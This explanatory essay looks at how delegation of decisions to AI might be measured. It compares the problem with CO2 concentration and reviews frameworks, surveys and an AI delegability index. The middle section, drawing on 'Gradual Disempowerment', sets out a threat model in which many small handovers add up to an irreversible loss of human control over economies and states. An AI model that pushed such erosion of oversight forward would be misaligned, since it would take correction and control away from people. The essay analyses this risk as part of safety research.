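# Measuring how much control people have handed to AI systems

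## Why climate policy has a single number and what an equivalent for AI would have to do

Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or group of people would otherwise have made. A bank delegates when a program refuses a loan and no officer looks at the file. An investor delegates when software picks which shares to sell, and a benefits office does so when a model chooses which claims to investigate. Lenders and stock traders have worked this way for decades, but the AI systems of the 2020s can make a far wider range of decisions. Each decision to delegate usually has an ordinary reason, such as speed or cost. Some researchers worry about how much of a society's decision-making has passed to machines in total, and whether people could take it back.

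Nobody publishes a total for how much control people have handed to AI systems, and nobody has agreed on how to calculate one. Climate policy has one number that governments, scientists and campaigners all use, the share of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. It stayed near 280 parts per million for the 10,000 years before the industrial revolution (Rasmussen, 2025, *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) put the global average for 2025 at 426.8 parts per million, as reported in Down To Earth's *Greenhouse gases hit record highs in 2025, locking in further global warming*.

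### How stations measure carbon dioxide

The longest direct record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere comes from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, took his first reading there, of 313 parts per million (ppm), on 29 March 1958, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began its own measurements in May 1974, and the two programmes have run in parallel since.

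A reading of 413 ppm means 413 molecules of CO2 in every million molecules of dry air. The measure is a fraction because the number of molecules in a cubic metre changes with air pressure, and it uses dry air because water vapour dilutes every other gas. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) gives the example of air that holds 413 ppm when dry but only 400.6 ppm when water vapour makes up 3% of it, with no CO2 added or removed. The difference equals about five years of the current rise.

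The Mauna Loa observatory draws air from the top of a 38-metre tower and freezes out the water in a cold trap. The air then flows between mirrors, where a laser shines through it and switches off. The more CO2 the air contains, the faster the light fades, and the instrument compares that rate with the rate at a wavelength CO2 does not absorb. Because instruments drift, the system samples a reference gas every hour and five gases of known composition about every two weeks. It also measures two tanks of known composition as if they were unknown, so that a wrong result reveals a fault.

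The monthly average excludes most hours. On sunny days, warm air rises from lower slopes where plants have been absorbing CO2, so its CO2 level is a poor guide to the rest of the planet. The scientists flag hours with upslope wind and hours when the reading fluctuates. In 2014, 38% of hours (3,323 of 8,760) had no flag. The flagged hours stay in the public file, so anyone who distrusts the selection can make their own.

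Scripps uses its own calibration, analyser and rules for choosing which hours to include. From 1974 to 2019, its monthly averages differed from NOAA's by an average of 0.07 ppm. Tans and Thoning estimate that the measurements are accurate to better than 0.2 ppm, less than a tenth of the current annual rise in CO2.

The curve climbs from year to year and also rises and falls with the seasons. It peaks in May, drops by about 7 ppm while the plants of the northern hemisphere grow, and climbs again from autumn. In May 2026 Scripps measured 432.00 ppm and NOAA 432.3. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* gives 429.12 ppm for July 2026, up from 427.87 a year earlier. Lava from Mauna Loa's eruption in November 2022 cut the access road to the observatory, so until July 2023 the readings came from Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north.

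### From tonnes emitted to parts per million

Governments can act on the flow of CO2, the amount emitted in a given period, while the stations measure the stock that has built up in the atmosphere. The conversion factor between them is 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 per ppm, the figure in the University of Cambridge's *Quantifying Emission Consequences*. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so one ppm of CO2 is 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles, each weighing 44 grams.

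Part of each year's emissions leaves the air again, because oceans, forests and soils absorb it. So:

rise in ppm = emissions in billions of tonnes × share that stays in the air ÷ 7.8

The Cambridge page gives the share of emissions that stays in the air as about 45%, so emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year add 40 × 0.45 ÷ 7.8, or 2.3 ppm a year. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that land and ocean took up 49% of human emissions over the past decade. That leaves about half in the air, so the same 40 billion tonnes would add 2.6 ppm.

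Actual emissions are above 40 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 43.3 billion for the year, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation. The formula gives a rise of 2.5 to 2.8 ppm, depending on the share of emissions that stays in the air. CSIRO's page projects a rise of 2.2 ppm, which would mean a share of only about 40% this year. The formula works well over a decade but only roughly over a single year, because the amount of CO2 that land absorbs varies with the weather. The increase slowed from 3.5 ppm in 2024 to 2.8 in 2025, and The Korea Times' *Global greenhouse gas levels hit new heights in 2025* (2026) reports that climatologists credited recovering forests and soils and fewer wildfires after the strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) of 2023 and 2024.

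The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere will still reach a new high, because even reduced emissions add to what is already there.

### Six properties that make the number useful

The reasons people trust and use this number have little to do with climate itself, and most are easy to overlook because they hold so reliably.

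Carbon dioxide concentration is measured in parts per million everywhere. Readings in Hawaii and Korea are comparable because laboratories trace their instruments' calibration back to 15 cylinders of gas that NOAA maintains for the WMO.

CO2 also stays in the air long enough for winds to carry it around the globe, so one well-placed station can represent much of the world. NOAA averages readings from four observatories, from Alaska to the South Pole, for its global estimate, but a single station works nearly as well. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* calls the Hawaiian record "usually a good guide" to the rise in the global average. The station's location matters because local conditions can affect its readings. Korean stations averaged 432.7 ppm in 2025, almost 6 ppm above the global average, and readings near the ground on a television mast in a Wisconsin forest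 rise sharply every summer evening when photosynthesis stops.

CO2 also accumulates. It affects the climate for decades to centuries, so today's level reflects the total people have emitted minus what nature has absorbed. Olson (2026), in *CO2 is piling up faster every decade*, points out that every annual average at Mauna Loa since 1959 has been higher than the one before. If a government misses a target one year, later cuts do not quickly remove the extra CO2.

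Every source's emissions can be converted into a contribution to the total, because a tonne of CO2 from a car has the same effect as a tonne from a steelworks. The arithmetic above converts both into parts per million. But tonnes are indistinguishable once they are in the air, so an air sample from Hawaii doesn't show who emitted what. Researchers use national accounts of fuel and industry to work out that China produces 32% of fossil emissions, and climate policy needs those accounts as well as the single number.

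Scientists have also studied the link to harm for well over a century. Svante Arrhenius published a quantitative account of CO2's effect on ground temperature in 1896. The Cambridge page gives a rule of thumb of 0.01°C of warming per ppm. For a more careful estimate, researchers calculate how much CO2 people can still emit before warming passes a given level. CSIRO's page gives 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate, and 1,035 billion tonnes for 2°C, which is 24 years. These carbon budgets are uncertain, but negotiators can use them to estimate how much warming a policy would cause.

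Finally, contributors cannot easily falsify the number. A company can under-report its emissions and a state can manipulate its inventory, but false reports don't change the CO₂ measured over Hawaii. Faking the curve would require corrupting both Scripps and NOAA, as well as stations in other countries. Spain's Izaña Observatory, for example, has its own series from 1984, and AEMET's *Record atmospheric CO₂ concentration at the Izaña Observatory in 2026* (2026) reports the same kind of peak. Stopping the measurements would be easier than falsifying them. Although the road to Mauna Loa has reopened, UC San Diego describes work at the observatory as limited to mission-critical functions until renovations finish.

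### Adding up different gases

This simple picture holds only for CO2. Methane, nitrous oxide and several industrial gases also trap heat, and a tonne of one does not cause the same warming as a tonne of another. To add them, scientists convert each into CO2-equivalent, the quantity of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. Over 100 years, a tonne of sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, counts as 24,300 tonnes of CO2.

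Measuring trapped heat over 100 years is a choice, and it affects how gases compare with CO2. Suppose a gas traps 100 times as much heat per tonne as CO2 but vanishes completely after ten years, while CO2 does not decay at all. Over 20 years, the gas traps (100 × 10) / (1 × 20) = 50 times as much heat as the same mass of CO2. Over 100 years, the factor falls to (100 × 10) / (1 × 100) = 10. Similarly, methane lasts only about a decade in the air, and its factor over 20 years is nearly three times its factor over a century. Sulphur hexafluoride survives for more than a thousand years, so a longer horizon raises its factor.

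Physics determines how quickly each greenhouse gas decays and how much heat it traps, but the choice of time horizon depends on how much people care about warming in 2046 compared with warming in 2126. Climate policy can work despite disagreement about the horizon, partly because CO2 dominates. By Down To Earth's account of NOAA's index, CO2 caused about 81% of the increase in the warming effect of long-lived greenhouse gases between 1990 and 2025. A measure of delegation to AI would have to add different kinds of things without a similarly dominant component.

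### Small handovers and a large total

Global warming has also served as a model for a wider class of danger. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes that some level of technology may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself far better than it does now. Bostrom sorts the ways this could happen by who does the damage. In one case, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people could devastate civilisation. In another, which he labels Type-2b and nicknames "worse global warming", a technology gives a great many actors a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilisation without anyone being malicious.

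An example with invented numbers shows how sensible decisions by each actor can leave everyone worse off. A thousand firms can each adopt a practice that earns the firm 10 and costs every firm, itself included, 0.02. Whatever the others do, a firm that adopts is better off by 9.98. But if all thousand adopt, each gains 10 and loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which leaves it 10 worse off than if none had adopted. A running total is worth having because no single adoption looks alarming.

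Delegation to AI belongs in this class if many actors gain from it, a typical handover does some damage, and the damage adds up to something terrible. The first condition is easy to show. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to show the other two without assuming a sudden leap in AI capability or scheming machines.

"Gradual Disempowerment" asks why economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot run without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more in the economy. Firms need workers, and they compete for the money those workers earn and spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems do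 the work better and more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and production follows the demand of somebody or something else. Likewise, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented.

The losses then reinforce each other. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but firms that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on changing the law and public opinion. Companies and officials that hold back from using AI lose ground to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and in their worst case people could no longer secure basic necessities.

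Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence over the economy shrinks. Output would rise and living standards might too, so a government that watched only the usual statistics would have no warning that people were losing influence.

### The doubt about harm

The main objection is that delegation may not be harmful, or that people could reverse it if it were. People have always handed decisions to employees, doctors, pension managers and members of parliament, and a person who can dismiss whoever decides for them has not obviously lost control. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a society could let them make most decisions and still choose its own direction. Some handovers surely improve the result, as when software catches a billing error that a clerk would miss.

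Kulveit and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that technology has usually raised human welfare. They reply that welfare rose because institutions needed people, and that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others. If institutions serve people chiefly because they depend on people, removing that dependence is dangerous even when every AI system behaves well. The danger is much smaller if laws, elections and ownership would be enough to keep institutions serving people. There is no historical test of this, because no economy or state has ever run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why the dependence is hard to notice. Their explanation for the lack of evidence is fair, but the central claim remains untested.

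Reversibility is easier to assess. A firm can switch off an AI system if the people who used to do the work are still employed there, but not if they left years ago and nobody has trained successors. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to stop early, because firms and workers won't invest in skills they think machines will soon take over. Researchers could look for this in apprenticeship and staffing figures without settling the philosophical questions. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, or whether there is one.

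All this gives us little reason to treat a high level of delegation as an amount of damage, as we nearly can with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. There is still good reason to measure delegation, because sceptics and worriers disagree about things that good data over time would help settle.

### What a figure for delegation would need

Such a series does not exist. In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux, two researchers at the American non-profit research institution RAND, wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose their own metrics, based on the groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. That gives them some interest in finding no established ones, but Kulveit and colleagues, who are not promoting an index, also list estimating the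 degree of disempowerment as work still to be done.

CO2 readings come from air that no emitter controls, whereas the records of what AI systems decide are held by the companies that build or use them. A company may want a low figure for its regulator and a high one for its investors. CO2 also mixes through the atmosphere, so a single station such as Mauna Loa can track the global level. No single site could do this for delegation to AI, because the share of trades that software makes in New York is no guide to who decides asylum claims in Berlin. Somebody has to collect the figures field by field and country by country.

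It is also unclear what accumulates when people delegate decisions to AI. The share of decisions that machines make can drop overnight if a firm or a ministry reverses its policy, whereas the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere cannot. The loss of trained people and working alternatives is more likely to build up over the years, and measuring it would take a different kind of figure from a count of decisions. Nor can anyone yet say how much harm a further percentage point of delegation does, whereas each additional ppm of CO2 adds roughly 0.01°C of warming. Moon and Boudreaux cite several theories on which a threshold exists, but none of them comes with an estimate like the 150 billion tonnes. Whether there is a threshold would matter a good deal to governments trying to cooperate.

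An equivalent for AI would first need a unit. Counting CO2 works because its molecules are all alike, but decisions vary widely in importance. An email provider's spam filter makes more decisions in a minute than a country's courts make in a year, so a plain count of machine decisions would mostly reflect spam filtering.

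## Choosing what to count as delegation

Researchers need to decide which events to count before they can choose a sensible unit. Suppose a hospital reports that 80% of its doctors use AI. The doctors might dictate their notes to a transcription program or let a model choose which patients to see first. The figure would be the same either way, so it wouldn't show how much the doctors still decide.

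### Four quantities that people report as one

Figures like the hospital's can measure four different things. Adoption is any use of AI, whether or not the AI decides anything. Delegability is how much of a task an AI system could take over, whether or not anyone has let it. Delegation is handing a decision over to an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct the system or take the decision back from it.

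Adoption, suitability for delegation, actual delegation and loss of control can vary separately. A novelist who asks a chatbot for synonyms has adopted AI but delegated almost nothing. An accountant whose firm bans AI may do work that would be easy to delegate, but do all of it by hand. A shopkeeper who lets software reorder her stock has delegated that task, but she can cancel the subscription and go back to counting stock herself. A town council may have automated only its payroll, but if the clerks who understood payroll have all retired, it has probably lost control of that function.

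Delegability, adoption, delegation and loss of control also change for different reasons. Delegability rises whenever a company releases a more capable model, even if nobody changes what they do. Adoption rises when an employer buys licences for its staff. Delegation can rise without new users or new technology, for instance when a programmer who used to approve each step of an AI system's work starts letting it proceed alone. Loss of control may go unnoticed until someone tries to take a task back, which makes it the hardest of the four to measure.

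*Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, a July 2025 blog post, has a finer list: how many people use AI, how often, for what share of their tasks, for which types of task, and with how much supervision. Only supervision bears directly on delegation. The post's supervision scale runs from avoiding AI, to using it and checking the output carefully, to trusting it to finish the task alone.

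Some researchers use "delegation" for something closer to loss of control. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use "cognitive delegation" to mean handing over reasoning until a person's own skill declines. They would detect it by testing people at intervals with the AI switched off and dividing the change in score by the time between tests. A clerk who scored 80 in January and 74 a year later (invented figures) would have a rate of −6 points a year. The rate could give early warning that a task was becoming hard to take back, but they have tried it only in a computer simulation.

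### The right to decide and control over the decision

Delegation is harder to recognise when a person still formally approves the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists terms for this, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The paper is about human organisations, where shareholders have the right to elect a company's directors but limited control over them, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

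In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that chance by working harder, though both dislike the extra effort. A boss who knows the projects picks her favourite. If she does not know and the subordinate does, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

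Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time. The boss makes the real choice in 20% of cases, the subordinate in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and neither does in the remaining 8%. If the boss then gets four times as many files, so that she is informed only 5% of the time, the subordinate's share rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. The boss keeps the right to decide every case, so a record of who holds that right would not change.

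The boss in this story is behaving sensibly. Her expected gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating

Here B is what her favourite project would earn her, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. If B is 100 and α is only 0.1, their interests barely agree. Before costs, approving unchecked proposals then gives her 20 + 0.72 × 10 = 27.2, while rejecting them all gives her 20, so she approves them. Control can therefore pass to a subordinate she has little reason to trust, provided the proposals are better for her on average than doing nothing, which Aghion and Tirole assume.

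Aghion and Tirole argue that overload and urgency are among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and software that sends an official hundreds of recommendations a day creates both. The rest of their theory applies less well to software. They also argue that a boss may gain from leaving a subordinate alone, because people investigate harder when nobody is likely to overrule them, but that incentive doesn't apply to a credit-scoring program.

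Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the distinction to research teams that include AI. They note that whoever controls which hypotheses or evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the outcome without having any right to approve it. They also attach authority to particular actions, so one participant may have the right to propose an experiment, another to approve it and another to stop it. In their view, human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. They add that researchers can test whether an approval is a rubber stamp.

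A measure of delegation could count either formal or real authority. Formal authority is easy to look up in laws, contracts and company procedures, but counting it will miss most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Real authority is closer to their concern but far harder to observe, because it depends on what the person knew when signing.

### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

Most decisions take several steps, and software can do some of them while people do the rest. Engineers once graded automation on a single scale. The best-known, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ten levels, from a person working without help to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it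 out. A system can therefore score high on one and low on another. Some AI companies still use a single scale for their own work. Anthropic's, for example, runs from AL0 to AL5.

The separate scores matter because an average can hide who decides. Imagine two orchards with frost heaters, and score each function from 0 to 10 (the scores are invented):

| | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Average |
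|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and a forecasting model warn the farmer, who decides and lights the heaters | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A worker types in thermometer readings and a program decides when to run the heaters | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The averages are equal, but only the second farmer has delegated the decision. A measure of delegation should therefore focus mainly on the score for choosing. The score for analysing should still be recorded, because a farmer who never sees the raw temperatures depends entirely on the forecast for what she knows about the temperature.

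All four functions concern a single case, but people also decide what the system is for and what it must never do, usually long before the case arrives. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a business-research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides a decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the result. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telephone company with more than fifty AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own). One NZ's leaders ruled that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use that constraint to decide which interactions an agent may handle alone. Somebody who counts only customer cases will find agents deciding most of them and will miss the framing decisions that people make. One NZ approved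 the material about itself, so we should treat the example as an illustration of the categories, not as evidence that the controls work.

### How people divide up a task they hand over

Ordinary users make similar distinctions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults in the United States about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to giving emotional support. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 judgments. They rated how much of each task they would want AI to do, how much collaboration with the AI it would need, and how far the AI should lead if a person and an AI worked on it together.

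How much people wanted AI to do varied a great deal by task. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), their answers averaged 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of judgments and none of it in 16%.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has at least four parts: execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. If delegation were a single scale from human to machine, people who wanted AI to do more should have seen less need for collaboration. The researchers found no such link after allowing for trust, expected savings and other factors. A one-point rise in the collaboration rating went with a change of 0.01 points in how much people wanted AI to do, which is indistinguishable from zero. A one-point rise in desired AI leadership went with an increase of 0.20 points in the same measure. In written answers, about 48%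 asked the AI to perform the task, 66% asked it to help or advise, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any.

The evidence is weaker for authority, which had no rating question, than for the parts people were asked to rate. Authority came up in the written answers, only 8.8% of which explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the person. People rated how much collaboration a task would need, which is slightly different from how much they wanted. The tasks were also hypothetical, and 88% of the sample called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Even so, a survey with only one question about "how much you let AI do" would group together people with very different arrangements.

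### The Agent Delegability Index

Researchers have measured delegability in the most detail because they can estimate it without access to private records. The Agent Delegability Index in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) scores how much of the world's paid work AI agents could take over.

They start from 18,796 descriptions of tasks in O\*NET, a United States database of what people in each occupation do. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, both made by Anthropic, rate every task against a fixed set of instructions. The technology they must assume is the AI agents available to the public in October 2026, which can run code, browse the web and operate a computer but have no body. They must judge what is technically feasible and ignore both the law and what employers do. Each task gets one of four levels:

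| Level | What the agent can do | What is left to the person | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no meaningful role | Nothing substantial | The whole task | 25.9% |
| 1, augmentation | Help at each step with drafts, searches or suggestions | Producing the output | 24.1% |
| 2, partial delegation | Complete substantial parts from a stated goal | At least one essential step, or checking and correcting the work | 47.6% |
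| 3, full delegation | Complete the whole task to the standard of a competent worker | Assigning the task and accepting the result | 2.4% |

The models also mark which of four barriers apply to each task, and a task can have several. The physical barrier applies when the task needs presence or handling. Accountability applies when a law, licence or professional liability requires a human to do the work or sign it. Trust applies when the task depends on care or persuasion in person, and access applies when it involves systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

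When the two models disagree, as they did for 32.5% of tasks, the index uses the lower level. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño then weight each task within its occupation by its importance multiplied by its frequency. As an invented example, suppose an occupation has three tasks with weights of 20, 10 and 20, rated at levels 2, 3 and 1. The occupation scores (20 + 10) ÷ 50 = 60% for at least partial delegation and 10 ÷ 50 = 20% for full delegation. A country's score is the average over its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. If 30% of workers had this job and the rest had a job scoring 10% for at least partial delegation, the country would score 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25% on that measure.

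Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that, across 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers, 35.2% of work is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. They describe these figures as shares of task time, but they weight tasks by importance and frequency, not by how long each task takes. Another version of the index, which uses the models' estimates of how much of each task's working time an agent could take over, gives 29.5%.

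Managers score 81.8% for at least partial delegation, clerical workers 78.3%, craft workers 17.4% and labourers in elementary jobs 12.3%. But managers have hardly any fully delegable work, because the models leave the decision with a person. Clerical workers have by far the most, and the models cite accountability for only 10.8% of their work, against 44.8% for professionals. Full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity, and longer ones usually include a step that needs a human. These task lengths are also the models' estimates, not measurements.

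High-income countries average 48.7% on the index and low-income countries 22.5%. The difference comes from the jobs people have. The index uses the same task descriptions for every country, all written for American workplaces, so it can't show whether an Indian bookkeeper's day differs from an American one's.

### How far to trust the ratings

A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with student helpers, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their agreement with the models' combined rating was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the level matched exactly for 71% of tasks. The two researchers had originally planned for three people to rate 1,500 tasks each, but they dropped that plan for reasons of time and cost before seeing any results, and disclosed the change. Nobody recorded which person rated which task, so the check can't show how much people disagree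 with each other. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, rated all 1,500 tasks and agreed at 0.87, but it comes from the same developer as the two rating models and may make the same mistakes.

The choice of model affects the headline figure far more than any statistical error. The published margin is 33.9% to 36.7%, but while Sonnet alone gives 35.3%, Haiku alone gives 51.4%. The wording of the instructions also affects the result. When Sonnet re-rated 1,500 tasks under a standard introduction that described it as a coding agent with tools, the share at level 2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. Agreement with the human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.61, which is a reason to prefer the neutral wording.

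Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also compared the index with older measures of exposure to AI. The best known, by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time needed to do it equally well. A task's exposure and delegability can differ. A radiologist may write reports much faster with a model but must still read the scan and sign the report. A chatbot did little to speed up reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an agent with access to both systems can do the whole task. Before the main ratings, the two researchers registered a prediction that the index would correlate with exposure across occupations at between 0.40 and 0.80, and said that anything higher would mean the index added little. The correlation was 0.93. They acknowledge that, by their own test, the index is not a new ranking of occupations, but argue that its value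 lies in the levels, the barriers and the coverage of countries.

### From delegable to delegated

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe the index as an upper bound on delegation and adoption figures as a lower bound. The upper bound holds if employers hand over only the tasks that agents do competently, but a firm may choose a cheap agent even if it does the task badly. If a reviewer stops reading the agent's work, partial delegation also becomes full delegation while the task's rating stays at level 2. The human raters put 50 of their 300 tasks at level 3, and the models put 42 of those 50 at level 2. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether somebody still had to check the agent's work.

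The lower bound is uncertain too. Across 101 countries, the index has a correlation of 0.86 with use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person. Richer countries have more office jobs and can more easily afford the product, so the two would rise together even if delegability had no influence on use. Across occupations, the correlation is 0.69. Both comparisons measure adoption by counting conversations with one company's chatbot. They don't record whether anyone let the chatbot decide, so they don't show how much of the delegable third of work people have delegated.

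Repeating the index every year would show how quickly delegability grows. The ratio of delegation to delegability would also be well worth knowing if someone could measure delegation. A government would be mistaken to read a rise in the index as a rise in delegation, because a new product can raise the score on the day it launches, even if no office has changed how it works.

### Decisions, hours, money, running time or tokens

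Decisions are the natural unit, since delegation is about who decides. Counting them works well within a narrow field where cases are similar, such as applications for consumer loans, but misleads across fields because decisions vary more. MIT CISR sorts decisions into four groups by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how bad a mistake would be). The routine group includes choosing which customers should receive an advert, and the strategic group includes balancing electricity use against service across a telephone network. Counting each group separately would keep the many decisions made by spam filters from obscuring the far fewer made by courts. However, someone would have to do the sorting, and a company could make its figures look better by classing more of its decisions as routine. It is also unclear where one decision ends. An agent that books a holiday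 may record forty choices of dates, filters, flights and seats, while the traveller would count one decision.

Delegation can be measured in task hours, the time a person would have needed to do the work. This allows comparison between different kinds of jobs, and governments already publish employment and hours by occupation, which provide the total needed to calculate AI's share. But time is a poor guide to importance. An official can sign an evacuation order in a minute and spend a week formatting the report on it. Task hours are also misleading when machines do work that no one would have paid people to do. Software that checks every card payment in a country, for example, would be credited with an enormous number of hours that people would never have worked.

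Money measures the stakes in trading, lending and buying, and companies keep audited records of it. But a total overstates the stakes when it counts the same money repeatedly. A program that buys and sells one £10 share 50 times in a day has a turnover of 50 × 2 × £10 = £1,000, and its owner ends the day with the £10 she started with. Decisions about asylum, parole or school places have no price, so the total would leave them out.

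Agent running time, the number of hours AI agents work, gives some indication of how long machines act without a person, and operators can log it automatically. But a faster chip shortens the running time for the same work, and an operator can run ten copies of an agent on one problem and discard nine of the answers. By this measure, a slow, wasteful system would appear to have received more authority than a quick one.

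Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and write. AI companies bill by the token, so they keep records that are probably accurate. Token counts measure how heavily people use language models, not how much they let the models decide. A model uses many tokens to summarise a long novel, which involves no decision on anyone's behalf, but may write only a few to approve a mortgage. Most trading programs and credit-scoring models use no tokens.

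Running time and tokens measure machine effort, so they are measures of adoption. Decisions, hours and money are better measures of what people have handed over. Within a single field, the number of decisions seems the best main measure, with money or hours alongside to show whether AI systems handle the large cases or the small ones. Weighting one field against another is a separate problem.

### When AI adds decisions nobody used to make

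A share also needs a denominator, and AI systems can change it. Suppose that people in a company make 100 decisions a month and AI makes none. A year later, people still make the same 100, and agents make 900 new small ones, such as adjusting the wording of automatic emails. In another company, agents take over 90 of the 100 decisions. All the numbers are invented:

| | Decisions by people | Decisions by AI | AI share of all decisions | Share of the original 100 that moved to AI |
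|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier, both companies | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Agents add 900 new decisions | 100 | 900 | 90% | 0% |
| Agents take over 90 decisions | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

The usual measure, the share of decisions made by AI, is 90% in both companies, even though people in the first still make every decision they made before. Carbon dioxide concentration is also a share, but it avoids this problem because emissions hardly change the total number of molecules in dry air.

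Weighting decisions by the money involved would help to tell the companies apart in some cases. If each of the 100 human decisions concerned £1,000 and each of the 900 new AI decisions £1, the AI share by value in the first company would be 900 ÷ 100,900, or about 0.9%. Looking at the total as well as the share would also help. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* gives the example of online shopping: if people shop online more often but the online share of their purchases stays flat, the internet has led them to buy more overall rather than just replacing trips to the shops. Similarly, if the AI share rises while the number of human decisions stays steady, AI has added decisions rather than just replacing human ones.

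The cleanest remedy is to take a fixed list of decisions that people made in some base year and track what happens to them, as in the last column. After ten years, some of those decisions will no longer exist, and the list will lack important new ones. New decisions can also weaken old ones. A manager who sets prices every Monday still makes her 52 decisions a year after software begins to adjust the same prices every hour. A base-year list would show her authority as intact, even though each price she sets now lasts an hour at most.

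MIT CISR reports that AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that One NZ's customers ask in its app. Some of those customers would otherwise have phoned a person, so the company has delegated those answers, but others would never have asked. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure delegation, which depends on what a person would otherwise have decided, and logs record only what happened.

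### Whether older software counts

A measure of delegation to AI needs a starting level, like the preindustrial 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide that climate scientists compare with today's air. The starting level for AI depends on what we call AI. For example, a bank might still use a program from 1995 that refuses any applicant with an unpaid court judgment. Such a program could have decided thousands of cases without a person looking at them.

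There is a good argument for counting a bank's use of a program that decides loan applications by a fixed rule as delegation. No human considers each application, so nobody is there to notice an unusual case. The argument against is that a person made the decision once, by choosing the rule, and the program only repeats it. Anyone at the bank can read the rule, predict what it will do and change it. This is much less true of a model trained on past loans, where staff choose the data and the goal but nobody chooses the rule. With an AI agent, staff may not even choose the list of possible actions.

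The trend is distorted whether or not fixed rules count as delegation. If they are excluded, a bank that replaces its rule-based 1995 program with a language model would show a large increase in delegation, although no person has handled those cases for thirty years. If they are included, lending and share trading would start near the top of the scale, and the measure would not show the change from a readable rule to an unreadable model, which may matter a great deal for control.

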